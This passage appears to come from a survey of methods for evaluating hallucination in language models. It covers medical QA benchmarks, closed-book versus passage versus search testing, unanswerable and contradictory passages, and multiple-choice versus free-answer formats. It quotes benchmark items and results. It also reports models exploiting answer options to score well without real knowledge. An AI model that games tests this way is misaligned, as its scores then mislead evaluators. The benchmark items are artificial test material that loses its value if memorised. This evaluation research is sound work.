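A factoid question that asks for the antidote to benzodiazepine overdose accepts only "flumazenil". If a model answers "naloxone", the evaluator can identify the error as an apparent confusion with opioid overdose, which naloxone reverses. Asking again would show whether the error is consistent. But a model that answers "flumazenil" gets full marks even if it can't identify when the drug is dangerous.

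A PubMedQA version might ask "Does flumazenil reverse sedation in suspected benzodiazepine overdose?" and supply the methods and results of a trial that found it did, so the label is "yes". If the model says "no", its answer is unfaithful to the passage, but the evaluator cannot tell whether the model misread the numbers, ignored the abstract or guessed. The model cannot name the wrong drug, because the question already names the right one. The evaluator can, however, change the evidence. If the trial had found a benefit in some patients and none in others, the label would become "maybe", and a model that still said "yes" would have overlooked the exception.

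An exam version could describe a patient who has swallowed diazepam together with a tricyclic antidepressant, and who is drowsy but breathing normally. The options are flumazenil, naloxone, a second sedative, and observation with supportive care. Observation with supportive care is correct because flumazenil can cause seizures in people who have taken tricyclics. Flumazenil is the correct answer to the factoid question, so the exam version tests whether a model can apply that fact to a patient. Because the options are fixed, it cannot reveal whether the model would have invented a drug in an open-ended answer, and blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

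In the original BioASQ item, the expert's ideal answer says flumazenil should be used in "all patients presenting with suspected benzodiazepine overdose" and does not mention seizures. One system in the competition replied with sentences from two abstracts, including a warning about seizures in patients who had also taken tricyclics. A grader who knew only the ideal answer might mark that warning as an unsupported addition, although it is the part of the reply a doctor would most need.

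### MedHallu: hallucinations written to order

Researchers need wrong answers to test a hallucination detector. To produce them for *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took the 1,000 hand-labelled PubMedQA items and 9,000 from a much larger part of the dataset, in which Jin and colleagues had automatically turned titles written as statements into questions. Pandit and Xu's team then gave the language model Qwen2.5-14B each item's question, abstract and true answer, and had it write a false answer of about the same length.

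Three other models, without seeing the abstract, then chose whichever of the true and false answers seemed more accurate. Pandit and colleagues kept a false answer if at least one model chose it, and classed it as easy if one did, medium if two did and hard if all three did. A separate program checked that the two answers did not mean the same thing. When repeated attempts failed, the researchers kept the false answer most similar to the true one and classed it as easy.

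For scoring, each detector received a question with an answer and classified the answer as hallucinated or not. The table gives F1, which here combines the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flagged.

| Detector | All, no abstract | All, with abstract | Hard, no abstract | Hard, with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 | 0.625 | 0.811 |
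| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.841 | 0.446 | 0.761 |
| Average of nine general models (without GPT-4o) | 0.533 | 0.784 | 0.412 | 0.716 |
| Average of four medical models | 0.522 | 0.660 | 0.449 | 0.620 |

F1, like accuracy, should be compared with a baseline. If half the answers shown are false, a detector that flags every answer has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. Without the abstract, only GPT-4o beat that, but GPT-4o mini still did better than guessing. It was usually right when it flagged an answer, with a precision of 0.772, and its F1 implies that it caught about half of the false ones. Providing the abstract raised F1 for every detector except OpenBioLLM, a model trained further on medical text, which fell from 0.484 to 0.424.

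Pandit and colleagues also gave the detectors the option to answer "not sure". GPT-4o's F1 rose to 0.795, but it gave a definite verdict on only 33.9% of the answers, so whether this is an improvement depends on who checks the rest.

The comparison between detectors is not quite fair because three of them, GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, were also used to select which false answers to keep. Each was therefore tested partly on answers it had already misjudged, much like a model tested on questions selected because it got them wrong. The size of this disadvantage is unknown because the filter compared two answers, while the test showed only one.

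A larger problem is that some of these answers are true. Pandit and colleagues classed 76% of them as misinterpretations of the question. In their example, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the "hallucinated" answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function, which does not answer the question. Their example of another category, incomplete information, is the answer "Penicillin kills bacteria" to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. A detector that looks for false statements would pass both answers, and MedHallu would count both as misses.

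Invented studies and statistics, the kind of medical hallucination many people worry about, make up 0.5% of the set, or about 50 answers. One detector, a Qwen model, caught 76.6% of these but only 54% of the incomplete answers. Pandit and colleagues conclude that subtle omissions are harder to detect than fabrication. This seems plausible, but 50 examples from one generator are weak evidence.

The false answers also come from a model that had the correct answer and was told to depart from it. A model that errs without such instructions lacks the fact, has learned a misconception or has misread the passage. MedHallu does not show how often any of these happens. It also does not distinguish confabulations from stable errors, because the detector did not write the answers it judges. To study these errors, evaluators need answers that models gave while trying to answer correctly, each checked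 by a specialist. *MedHal* (2025), which introduces another artificial dataset, acknowledges that expert review remains the most reliable method and explains that it uses artificial data because expert review takes so much time.

### Names, dates and harm

Genes and drugs often have several names, so BioASQ's experts list as many synonyms for an answer as they can think of. "CaM kinase II" and "CAMK2", for example, count as the same answer. After each round, the experts read the systems' replies and add correct names they had missed. In *Overview of BioASQ 2025*, Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2025) warned that the factoid and list scores published before this step were probably too low. An evaluator who writes new biomedical questions should also have a specialist read the rejected replies before calculating a hallucination rate.

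A more lenient grader would solve part of this problem but could also accept wrong answers. If it ignores small differences in spelling, it may accept KRAS G12D as the target of sotorasib, when the right answer is KRAS G12C. Long replies are even harder to grade. For STARD10, the reference answer "lipid transfer protein" is not enough to decide whether "promoting the breakdown of lipids in the liver" should count as correct. In BioASQ, the expert who wrote a question marks the paragraphs that answer it. Few other evaluators have the resources to do this, and even trained people disagree about some answers. The PubMedQA trainee who worked without the conclusions disagreed with the final label on 22% of the test questions.

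Medical answers also go out of date, and the questions often contain no word such as "current" to show that this could happen. Krithara and colleagues point out that BioASQ's experts can use only the articles available in the year they write. The competition has a separate task, Synergy, for topics where research is still developing. Its experts return to open questions as new papers appear, and close a question when they have a satisfactory answer that they do not expect to change. In 2025, 27 of its 74 questions were still open from the year before, and the experts updated those answers with newer evidence. Ordinary BioASQ questions cover more settled topics, so fewer of their answers should need changing, but an evaluator who uses items from 2013 ought to have a sample rechecked.

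PubMedQA labels stay valid as long as the model is given the abstract, because the question is about what that study found. *MedCite* (2025) and *SEMA-RAG* both use the 500 test questions without their abstracts but keep the labels. The statin question then becomes a question about statins in general, while its label is still based on 221 patients who had surgery at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. If a larger trial later found no benefit, the benchmark would count a "no" answer based on that trial as a hallucination.

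Finally, a benchmark usually gives every wrong answer the same weight. Leaving NELL-1 out of a list of genes wastes some of a researcher's time, while giving flumazenil to the wrong patient can cause a seizure. Two models that each answer 5% of questions wrongly could therefore cause very different amounts of harm. The sources of the questions make error rates an even weaker guide to harm. BioASQ's questions come from researchers, PubMedQA's from the titles of papers, and the exam sets' from examiners, who usually supply all the facts that matter, whereas a patient may not think to mention taking an antidepressant. Evaluators who want to estimate clinical risk can ask doctors to rate how dangerous each false answer would be, and can add cases in which the usual treatment is wrong for the person described.

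## Deciding whether the model sees a source passage

When they can see the source passages, recent models answer so many SQuAD, TriviaQA and BioASQ questions correctly that too few errors remain to study confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues therefore asked the questions closed-book, without the passages. On a test of 400 questions, a model with 95% accuracy makes 20 errors, while one with 60% accuracy makes 160.

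One test question asks when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The correct answer is 1 October 1998. An evaluator can ask the question under four conditions, and a wrong answer means something different in each.

| Condition | What the model sees besides the question | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | The model lacks the fact or learned it wrongly |
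| Correct passage | A paragraph that gives the date | The model misreads or ignores the text |
| Search | Whatever pages a search tool returns | The search misses the right page, or the model misuses it |
| Faulty passage | A paragraph that omits the date or gives a false one | The model invents a date, or repeats the false one |

### Taking the passage away

The BSkyB question comes from SQuAD. Removing the paragraphs turns SQuAD from a reading test into a memory test, although the questions and reference answers stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues call SQuAD a reading-comprehension set when describing its origin, but list it under "general knowledge" in describing their own experiment. If a results table is labelled only "SQuAD", readers can't tell whether the model saw the paragraphs.

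A model that answers correctly when given a passage may not have used it, since the answer could have come from training data such as Wikipedia. Asking the same questions closed-book, without the passages, helps separate these cases. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right closed-book and 95 right with the passages, at least 45 of its correct answers depended on the text. The other 50 could have come from the passages or from training.

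Closed-book results also depend on whether the model has partial knowledge of a subject. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and the same questions about invented ones. Models tended to decline questions about the invented items and to give false answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure paper leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile, while an invented one leaves none. If they are right, an evaluator who tests a model only on invented items will overestimate its caution.

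### Detector scores with and without passages

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, ran hallucination detectors on SQuAD questions both with and without the paragraphs. They used 500 questions and two models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The table gives AUROC for ordinary semantic entropy and four other detectors:

- A second version of semantic entropy uses a more elaborate method to decide which answers mean the same thing.
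- Semantic Reformulation Entropy (SRE), the detector that the researchers propose, uses that same method and also rephrases the question three ways before sampling answers.
- P(True) uses the probability that the model assigns to its own answer being true.
- EV converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measures how far apart they are.

| Detector | Llama, no passage | Llama, passage | Qwen, no passage | Qwen, passage |
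|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.766 | 0.614 | 0.669 | 0.533 |
| Semantic entropy, better grouping | 0.800 | 0.730 | 0.701 | 0.706 |
| SRE | 0.806 | 0.711 | 0.754 | 0.705 |
| P(True) | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.719 | 0.650 |
| EV | 0.728 | 0.755 | 0.634 | 0.702 |

The score for ordinary semantic entropy dropped by about 0.15 with each model, to little better than chance for Qwen. On TriviaQA, which the researchers ran only closed-book, the score was 0.828 with Llama and 0.817 with Qwen.

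Tong and colleagues attribute the low scores with passages to the rarity of hallucinations. They do not report how many answers were wrong, but the share can be estimated from their F1 scores. If a share *p* of the answers is wrong, a detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). One detector in the study ranked answers worse than chance, so it probably got its best F1 by flagging every answer. With Llama, that F1 was 0.885 without passages, which implies that about 79% of the answers were wrong, and 0.276 with passages, which implies about 16%. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 72% without passages and 7% with them.

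Errors were therefore much rarer with passages, but this explains only part of the result. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones in pairs, so having few wrong answers makes it less precise but does not systematically lower it. With about 37 errors, Qwen's 0.533 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way. EV was measured with equally few errors and did not drop. Better grouping also removed all of semantic entropy's drop for Qwen and about half of it for Llama, so the ordinary version must often have grouped answers incorrectly by meaning. Some of the remaining drop may come from errors in which the model misreads a sentence the same way each time. Semantic entropy cannot detect these errors because the wrong answers are consistent, but Tong and colleagues did not count them separately.

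F1 is much more sensitive to the number of errors. For semantic entropy with Llama, the best F1 fell from 0.885 in the closed-book test to 0.300 with passages. The method still did no worse than flagging every answer, which scores 0.885 in the closed-book test and slightly below 0.300 with passages.

Providing passages also changed which detector ranked first. SRE had the highest AUROC in all four closed-book comparisons, two on SQuAD and two on TriviaQA. With passages, EV led for Llama, and a version of EV that also rephrases the question led for Qwen. The gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but developers of tools that answer from documents should not choose a detector based on closed-book results.

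### Passages that lack the answer

Users often ask about something that a document does not mention. Version 2.0 of SQuAD, which Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang released in 2018, tests this by adding more than 50,000 questions that their paragraphs cannot answer. Crowdworkers wrote each new question while looking at a paragraph. The question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, which the paragraph mentions but does not name. The paragraph then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, so a system that looks for the nearest name of a law will pick that act when it should reply that the paragraph gives no answer.

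A strong system of the time scored 86% on SQuAD 1.1 and 66% on SQuAD 2.0, measured by word overlap with the reference answers. About half of the test questions in SQuAD 2.0 had no answer in the passage, so a system that always abstained would have scored around 50%.

Farquhar and colleagues used version 1.1 because the added questions are "deliberately constructed to induce mistakes" and so do not cause confabulations in practice. Given a decoy such as the Bald Eagle Protection Act, a model tends to repeat the same wrong answer on every attempt, whereas a confabulated answer changes between attempts. The added questions also make little sense in a closed-book test, because the benchmark would mark a model wrong for correctly recalling the whaling treaty's name, the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling.

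Tong and colleagues drew their SQuAD questions from version 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, but they do not state whether they kept those. Qwen's error rate of about 7% with passages suggests that they dropped most of them. If they did not, some of the closed-book "errors" were replies to questions that had no reference answer, and their comparison is less trustworthy.

More recently, Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* tested 16 language models in September 2026 on pairs of web pages that differed by one row. Only one page in each pair contained the requested fact, but both contained a decoy, such as the old price "Was $493.00" on a page without a current price. When the fact was missing, the models made up an answer in 20.2% of cases if the prompt told them to return nothing for missing facts and not to guess, and in 70.7% without that instruction.

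Earn an Honest Dollar has a commercial interest in the subject because it runs a marketplace for services sold by AI agents. It also ran each model only once on about 36 pages with a missing fact. Even so, all 16 models made up fewer answers with the instruction, which is unlikely to be chance. The instruction helped some models more than others. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from making up 24 of 34 answers without it to 3 of 35 with it, while Gemma 4 31B went from 26 of 36 to 13 of 36. Evaluators who report how a model handles missing facts should therefore publish the exact prompt.

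Missing facts are also a problem in long documents. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked 204 questions about a metric missing from the document the model had to search. In results updated in August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided making up evidence in 98.1% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81.4%. Opus failed almost ten times as often as GPT-5.5, a difference that a test with only answerable questions could not have shown.

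A useless model that always replied "not stated" would get a perfect score on both of these measures. SQuAD 2.0 guards against this by mixing answerable and unanswerable questions. Paired web pages can do the same if the evaluator also reports how often the model found the facts that were on the page.

### Passages that contradict what the model learned

If the paragraph about BSkyB gave the launch date as 1 October 1996, a model that had learned the true date could answer with either date. To study such conflicts, an evaluator must first get the model's closed-book answer and then supply a passage with a different one. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou did this in 2024 with ClashEval, a set of more than 1,200 questions in six subject areas, including drug doses and Olympic records, each with a relevant passage. They altered the answers in the passages by amounts ranging from slight to absurd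 and tested six models, including GPT-4o. When a model had answered correctly without the passage, it adopted the passage's false answer more than 60% of the time. The further the false answer was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it.

These models are now old, so the 60% is a poor guide to current ones, but the scoring problem has not changed. As in the fado example, one reply ("1996") is faithful to the passage and the other ("1998") is factual. Which one is an error depends on whether the question was "When does the passage say the service launched?" or "When did it launch?" Fan and colleagues object that faithfulness tests in general partly measure how well a model follows an instruction to use only the given text. A model that replies "1998" may have understood the passage and disregarded the instruction.

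For many users, the most useful reply would give the passage's date and add that it appears to be wrong. A grader that checks for a single reference answer can't properly score such a reply. The evaluator can instead sort replies by whether they repeat the passage, give the true answer, or point out the conflict.

Altered passages can also test whether a model read the text. If a passage's date is changed to 1996 and the model answers "1996", it can hardly have remembered that date, so the answer is good evidence that it read the passage. A changed date is therefore a better test of reading than the original paragraph, as long as the prompt clearly asks for what the passage states.

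### Letting the model search

A model with a search tool has to find the passage before it can read it, so a wrong answer can come from a failed search or a reading error. Suppose a search returns the right page for 80 of 100 questions. The model answers 76 of those correctly, and it gets 5 of the other 20 right from memory. Of its 19 errors, 4 are reading errors and 15 followed a failed search. Perfect reading would eliminate only the 4. An evaluator can separate the two kinds of error by saving the pages that the search returned, or by asking the 19 questions again with the correct passage supplied.

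Search makes short factual questions far easier. GPT-4o got 38.2% of SimpleQA right closed-book, but Fan and colleagues report that a version of it with search reached 90%, and GPT-5-thinking with search reached 95.1%. About 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty, so 95.1% is close to the highest score a model could get by answering correctly. SimpleQA therefore hardly separates models that can search, though it still separates models tested closed-book.

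Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult even when models can use search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns. Except in programming, the prompts include an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

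A model grader then takes up to five claims from each reply and looks for the cited source, reading the full web page or PDF where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist as cited or does not support the claim. In one example, a reply correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but describes the benchmark's questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change. A grader that checked only whether the paper existed would have passed this claim.

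The hallucination rate for the first three subjects is the share of checked claims that fail. For programming, it is the share of replies that use a nonexistent package, function or installation command. The table gives the rates, in percent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
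|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Opus had a higher average rate than GPT-5.2 without search but a lower one with search, so the ranking from either condition would be wrong for the other. The averages are also hard to interpret because they combine shares of claims with shares of whole replies.

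Search did not help GPT-5.2 with legal cases or Opus with programming, but neither model's rate rose enough to conclude that search did harm. The increase for Opus is about 20 of 600 replies, which could easily be chance. Having GPT-5.2 reason for longer before answering affected its rate on legal cases more than search did, raising it from 28.8% at the low setting to 33.5% at the medium one.

Where search helped, it eliminated a larger share of faulty references than of unsupported claims. On research papers, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share that the cited source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus, faulty references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.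 They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which they think probably explains the gap between the two. If so, part of Opus's advantage comes from citing sources that are easier to read rather than from reading more carefully.

These rates count a claim as hallucinated if the cited page does not contain it, even if the claim is true. The grader also makes mistakes. It agreed with two postgraduate students on 87.9% of the decisions about whether the source supported the claim, across about 120 claims that the students had labelled by hand.

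Follow-up questions add another source of error because the model's earlier replies become part of its prompt, so a false citation in one reply gives the model a faulty passage of its own making for the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies turned up again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates also changed over the three turns, which a benchmark of single questions would not have shown. They rose in the subjects that required citations and fell in programming, apparently because the programming follow-ups were narrower.

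### Which condition to use

Closed-book testing suits evaluators who want to know what a model retained from training, or who need many errors to test a detector on. It is also cheap and easy to repeat because it doesn't need a search engine. But it poorly predicts how an assistant that can look things up will perform, as GPT-4o's results on SimpleQA show.

For a tool that answers from contracts or patient records, the evaluator should supply the documents and include questions whose answers are not in them, about as often as users ask such questions. The share of these questions can change which model scores better. Suppose model A answers 2% of the answerable questions wrongly and makes up an answer to 40% of the others, while model B answers 5% of the answerable questions wrongly and makes up an answer to 5% of the others. A test with only answerable questions favours A. If one question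 in ten has no answer in the documents, A gives a wrong or made-up answer to 5.8% of all questions and B to 5%.

Only a test with search switched on covers the whole of a search assistant. The evaluator should record the test date and save the pages the search returns, since the same query may return different pages a month later. If users will rely on citations, the test should also require the model to cite its sources. Contradictory passages are worth adding when the documents may be outdated or wrong, as in a hospital that keeps old dosing guidelines on file. In that case, the evaluator has to decide in advance whether the tool should report what the guideline says, correct it, or warn the reader about the contradiction.

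## Choosing the answer format

To test whether a model has learned that BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998, an evaluator can ask it to confirm the date, pick it from a list, copy it from a passage or write it unaided. The format limits the errors the model can make. For example, a model cannot invent a date if it can only reply with one letter, but in a paragraph it can give the right date and still make false statements around it. The table lists six formats, from the most restrictive to the least.

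| Format | What a hallucination could look like | What the score does not reveal | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no ("Did it launch in 1998?") | "No" | Which date the model would have given | A program compares one word |
| Multiple choice | The letter beside a wrong date | Lucky guesses, and dates the model would have invented | A program compares one letter |
| Span copied from a passage | Another date from the same passage | Dates the model would have invented | A program compares the words |
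| Short phrase | Any wrong date, including an invented one | How the model reached its answer | A program compares the words, with some mistakes |
| Full sentence | A wrong date, or a false detail beside the right one | False details that the reference answer does not cover | A person or a model grader compares meanings |
| Paragraph | Several false statements among true ones | How many statements are false, if the whole text gets one mark | Someone splits the text into claims and checks each |

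Farquhar and colleagues chose free answers over multiple choice because language models can write whole sentences and a fair test should reflect that. They also ran a version that asked for the shortest possible answers, which a program could grade. The program accepted an answer if its F1 with the reference answer, here a measure of shared words, was above 0.5. This rule takes little computation, but it can accept wrong answers. If the reference answer is "1 October 1998", then "1 October 1996" would pass because two of its three words match, for an F1 of 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues considered the rule's error small on these question sets, but they used it only for the short answers.

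An answer written as a full sentence can contain errors that the grader does not check. "Fado is the national music of Portugal, which borders Italy" contains the right answer and a false statement about geography. A grader that checks only whether the reply means the same as "Portugal" may well accept it.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and picks at random on the other 40. It should get about 10 of those right, so it scores 70%. The standard correction estimates the share it knew from its accuracy *A* and the number of options *k*:

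(*A* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Correcting for guessing gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. The same model would score 80% on yes/no questions and 64% on questions with ten options, and the correction gives 60% in both cases.

The correction works only if a model that has not learned the answer is equally likely to choose any of the options. If the model can rule out two wrong options on each of the 40 questions, it gets 20 of them right and scores 80%, which the correction lowers to 73%. If each of the 40 questions instead lists a misconception that the model has learned, it gets none right and scores 60%, which the correction lowers to 47%.

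The assumption seems to hold in some tests. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models which of several ways to train a small neural network would work best, and varied the number of options from two to ten. The accuracy of all four models fell roughly as random guessing predicts as the number of options grew. The wrong options were other training setups from the same pool rather than decoys someone had written, which may explain the good fit.

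Other models favour an option because of its position. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), shuffling the options changed 59.1% of a model's answers on MedMCQA. The model chose option A 45.9% of the time, although A was right for only 32.2% of the questions. A model that always answered A would therefore have scored 32.2%, but the correction assumes that a model without knowledge scores 25%. Evaluators can remove this advantage by spreading the right answers evenly over the positions.

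Even an accurate correction for guessing does not measure fabrication. The model in the example lacks the answers to 40 questions, but the grader marks only 30 wrong, and none of the 30 looks invented because the test writer supplied every option. Without options, the model might make up answers to all 40 questions or abstain on all 40. Its multiple-choice score would be 70% in either case.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that models that calculated a badly wrong value without answer options often calculated the same value when given options, then picked the nearest one. In the clearest cases, they stated that their result was not among the options. A grader that checks only the chosen letter marks such a reply correct and misses the calculation error.

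### Answering without the question

The options alone can contain enough information to identify the right one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not trained on. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more options, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The last column shows the results after the guessing correction.

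| Benchmark | Options | Random guessing | Accuracy without the question | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro's additional options made the right answer easier to pick out, although they were meant to make the test harder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, and they apparently differ from the right answers in ways that a model can learn. These figures show how much information the options contain, but an ordinary model may use less of it. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B reached 23% on MMLU-Pro.

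In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models, without special training, the answer options but not the questions, and read samples of their reasoning. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some correct answers came from shallow reasoning. One hidden question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

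More often, the models tried to infer the missing question. On ARC, their guesses matched the real question in 83% of the cases where the model then chose the correct answer, and in 9% of the cases where it did not. Balepur and colleagues argue that inferring the question takes real knowledge, so a high score without the question does not prove that a test is flawed. They could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. Either way, the options give the model information that a user asking an ordinary question would not.

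### The same questions without options

Chandak and colleagues also did the reverse, giving four models the questions without the options. They graded 800 replies to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Without their options, many questions were too vague or had several right answers. Removing these left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

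On the remaining questions, they compared the human grades with ordinary multiple-choice marking and with what they call answer matching, in which a model grades each response against a reference answer. The best matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and multiple choice agreed much less. On competition mathematics, where a program can verify free answers, the agreement was 0.97 for a small matching model and 0.26 for multiple choice, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was marked correct on multiple choice but could not produce the answer itself.

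Removing the options lowered scores on the filtered GPQA-Diamond questions by more than 20 percentage points across models, and the best model reached only 60%. It also changed the ranking, with some openly available models, such as Llama 4 Scout, falling and several commercial chat models, including GPT-4.1 nano, rising. Answer matching cost no more overall than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when given options.

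Two 2026 studies repeated the comparison with newer models. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 four-option medical questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets (practice cases for the US licensing exam). Mean accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. Correcting for guessing lowers the 82.3% to 76.4%, so random guessing explains about 6 points of the 31-point gap.

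Some of the remaining 25 points probably come from questions that make no sense without their options. One MedMCQA item begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and a model could complete it with many true statements about that tooth. Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options from all 2,576 questions, whereas Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of theirs. The grader is a less likely cause, since a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49.

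*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats on one day's news questions, using six chatbots that could search the web. Over 850 pairs of replies, accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three models graded the free-text replies. Here the guessing correction accounts for only about 3 of the 16 points. The options may also have helped the chatbots search. If a chatbot finds a figure that isn't among the options, it may keep searching, whereas without options it may stop at that figure.

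The six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, unlike the models that Chandak and colleagues tested. The two results are compatible because rankings are less likely to change when there are fewer models with larger gaps between them. An evaluator choosing between two similar models should not assume that a multiple-choice ranking will hold for free answers.

Options can also make a weaker model look closer to a stronger one. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, developers' larger models led their smaller ones by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports a similar effect for pruned models, which have had parts removed to make them cheaper to run. These models lost 21% of the accuracy they could lose when they wrote their answers and 5% when they chose from a list. Using wrong options that were spelled more like the right one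 made little difference.

The benefit of options depends on when the model sees them. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and measured "exploitation", the accuracy with options minus the accuracy expected from a model that answers what it can without options and guesses the rest. For the model in the guessing example, which knows 60% of the answers and scores 70%, exploitation is zero. Most models had positive values, and those with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without, before correcting for guessing. Part of that gap may come from the grading program, which could reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

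When models had to reason before they saw the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good predictor of free-response performance. An evaluator with few resources for grading can therefore collect a free response first, then ask the model to match it to an option. This works less well for models that always reason before replying, since they can reconsider the question once they see the options.

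### Removing the right option

Removing the correct option is another way to test whether a model depends on the options. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then reviewed the changed questions and confirmed that this was the correct choice in 68 of them. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original and changed versions.

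| Model | Original | Right option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, had the smallest drops. Because there were only 68 questions, the size of each drop is uncertain, and DeepSeek-R1's could plausibly be from 3 to 19 points. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar patterns, since both versions require the same medical reasoning.

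Exam questions usually ask for the best of the listed answers, which could also explain the drop. A model that could name the right treatment may choose the closest alternative when the right one is not listed. That answer is still wrong, but it does not show that the model lacked the medical knowledge. Asking the same 68 questions without options would help separate the two explanations.

"None of the other answers" is also correct on every question in the test, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. Raman and colleagues avoided this by adding a similar option to every question and making it correct in only one out of *k*. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose this option on 58% of the questions where it was right and 6% of those where it was wrong. The model rejected all the listed answers too rarely, which fits the idea that models settle for one of them.

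A test that lists "I don't know" as an option may greatly overestimate how often a model will give that answer when it isn't listed. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested two Qwen models on questions with deliberately corrupted inputs. At the heaviest level of corruption, they scored 57% to 72% when they could select a listed abstention and 8% to 22% when they had to decline in their own words.

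### Splitting a paragraph into claims

A paragraph can be mostly true, so marking it simply right or wrong gives a reader little information. Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem when they built FactualBio, a set of short biographies. They chose 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, which made errors likely. GPT-4 wrote a paragraph on each person and then split the paragraphs into factual claims. The researchers agreed with every split and checked the claims by hand. They found that 45 of the 150 claims were false, a hallucination rate of 30%.

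The rate would be much higher if the unit were the biography. The biographies average about seven claims each. If every claim had an independent 30% chance of being false, about 92% of seven-claim biographies would contain at least one error. Real errors probably cluster in the biographies of the most obscure people, which would lower that figure. Clustering also makes 150 claims about 21 people weaker evidence than 150 claims about 150 people.

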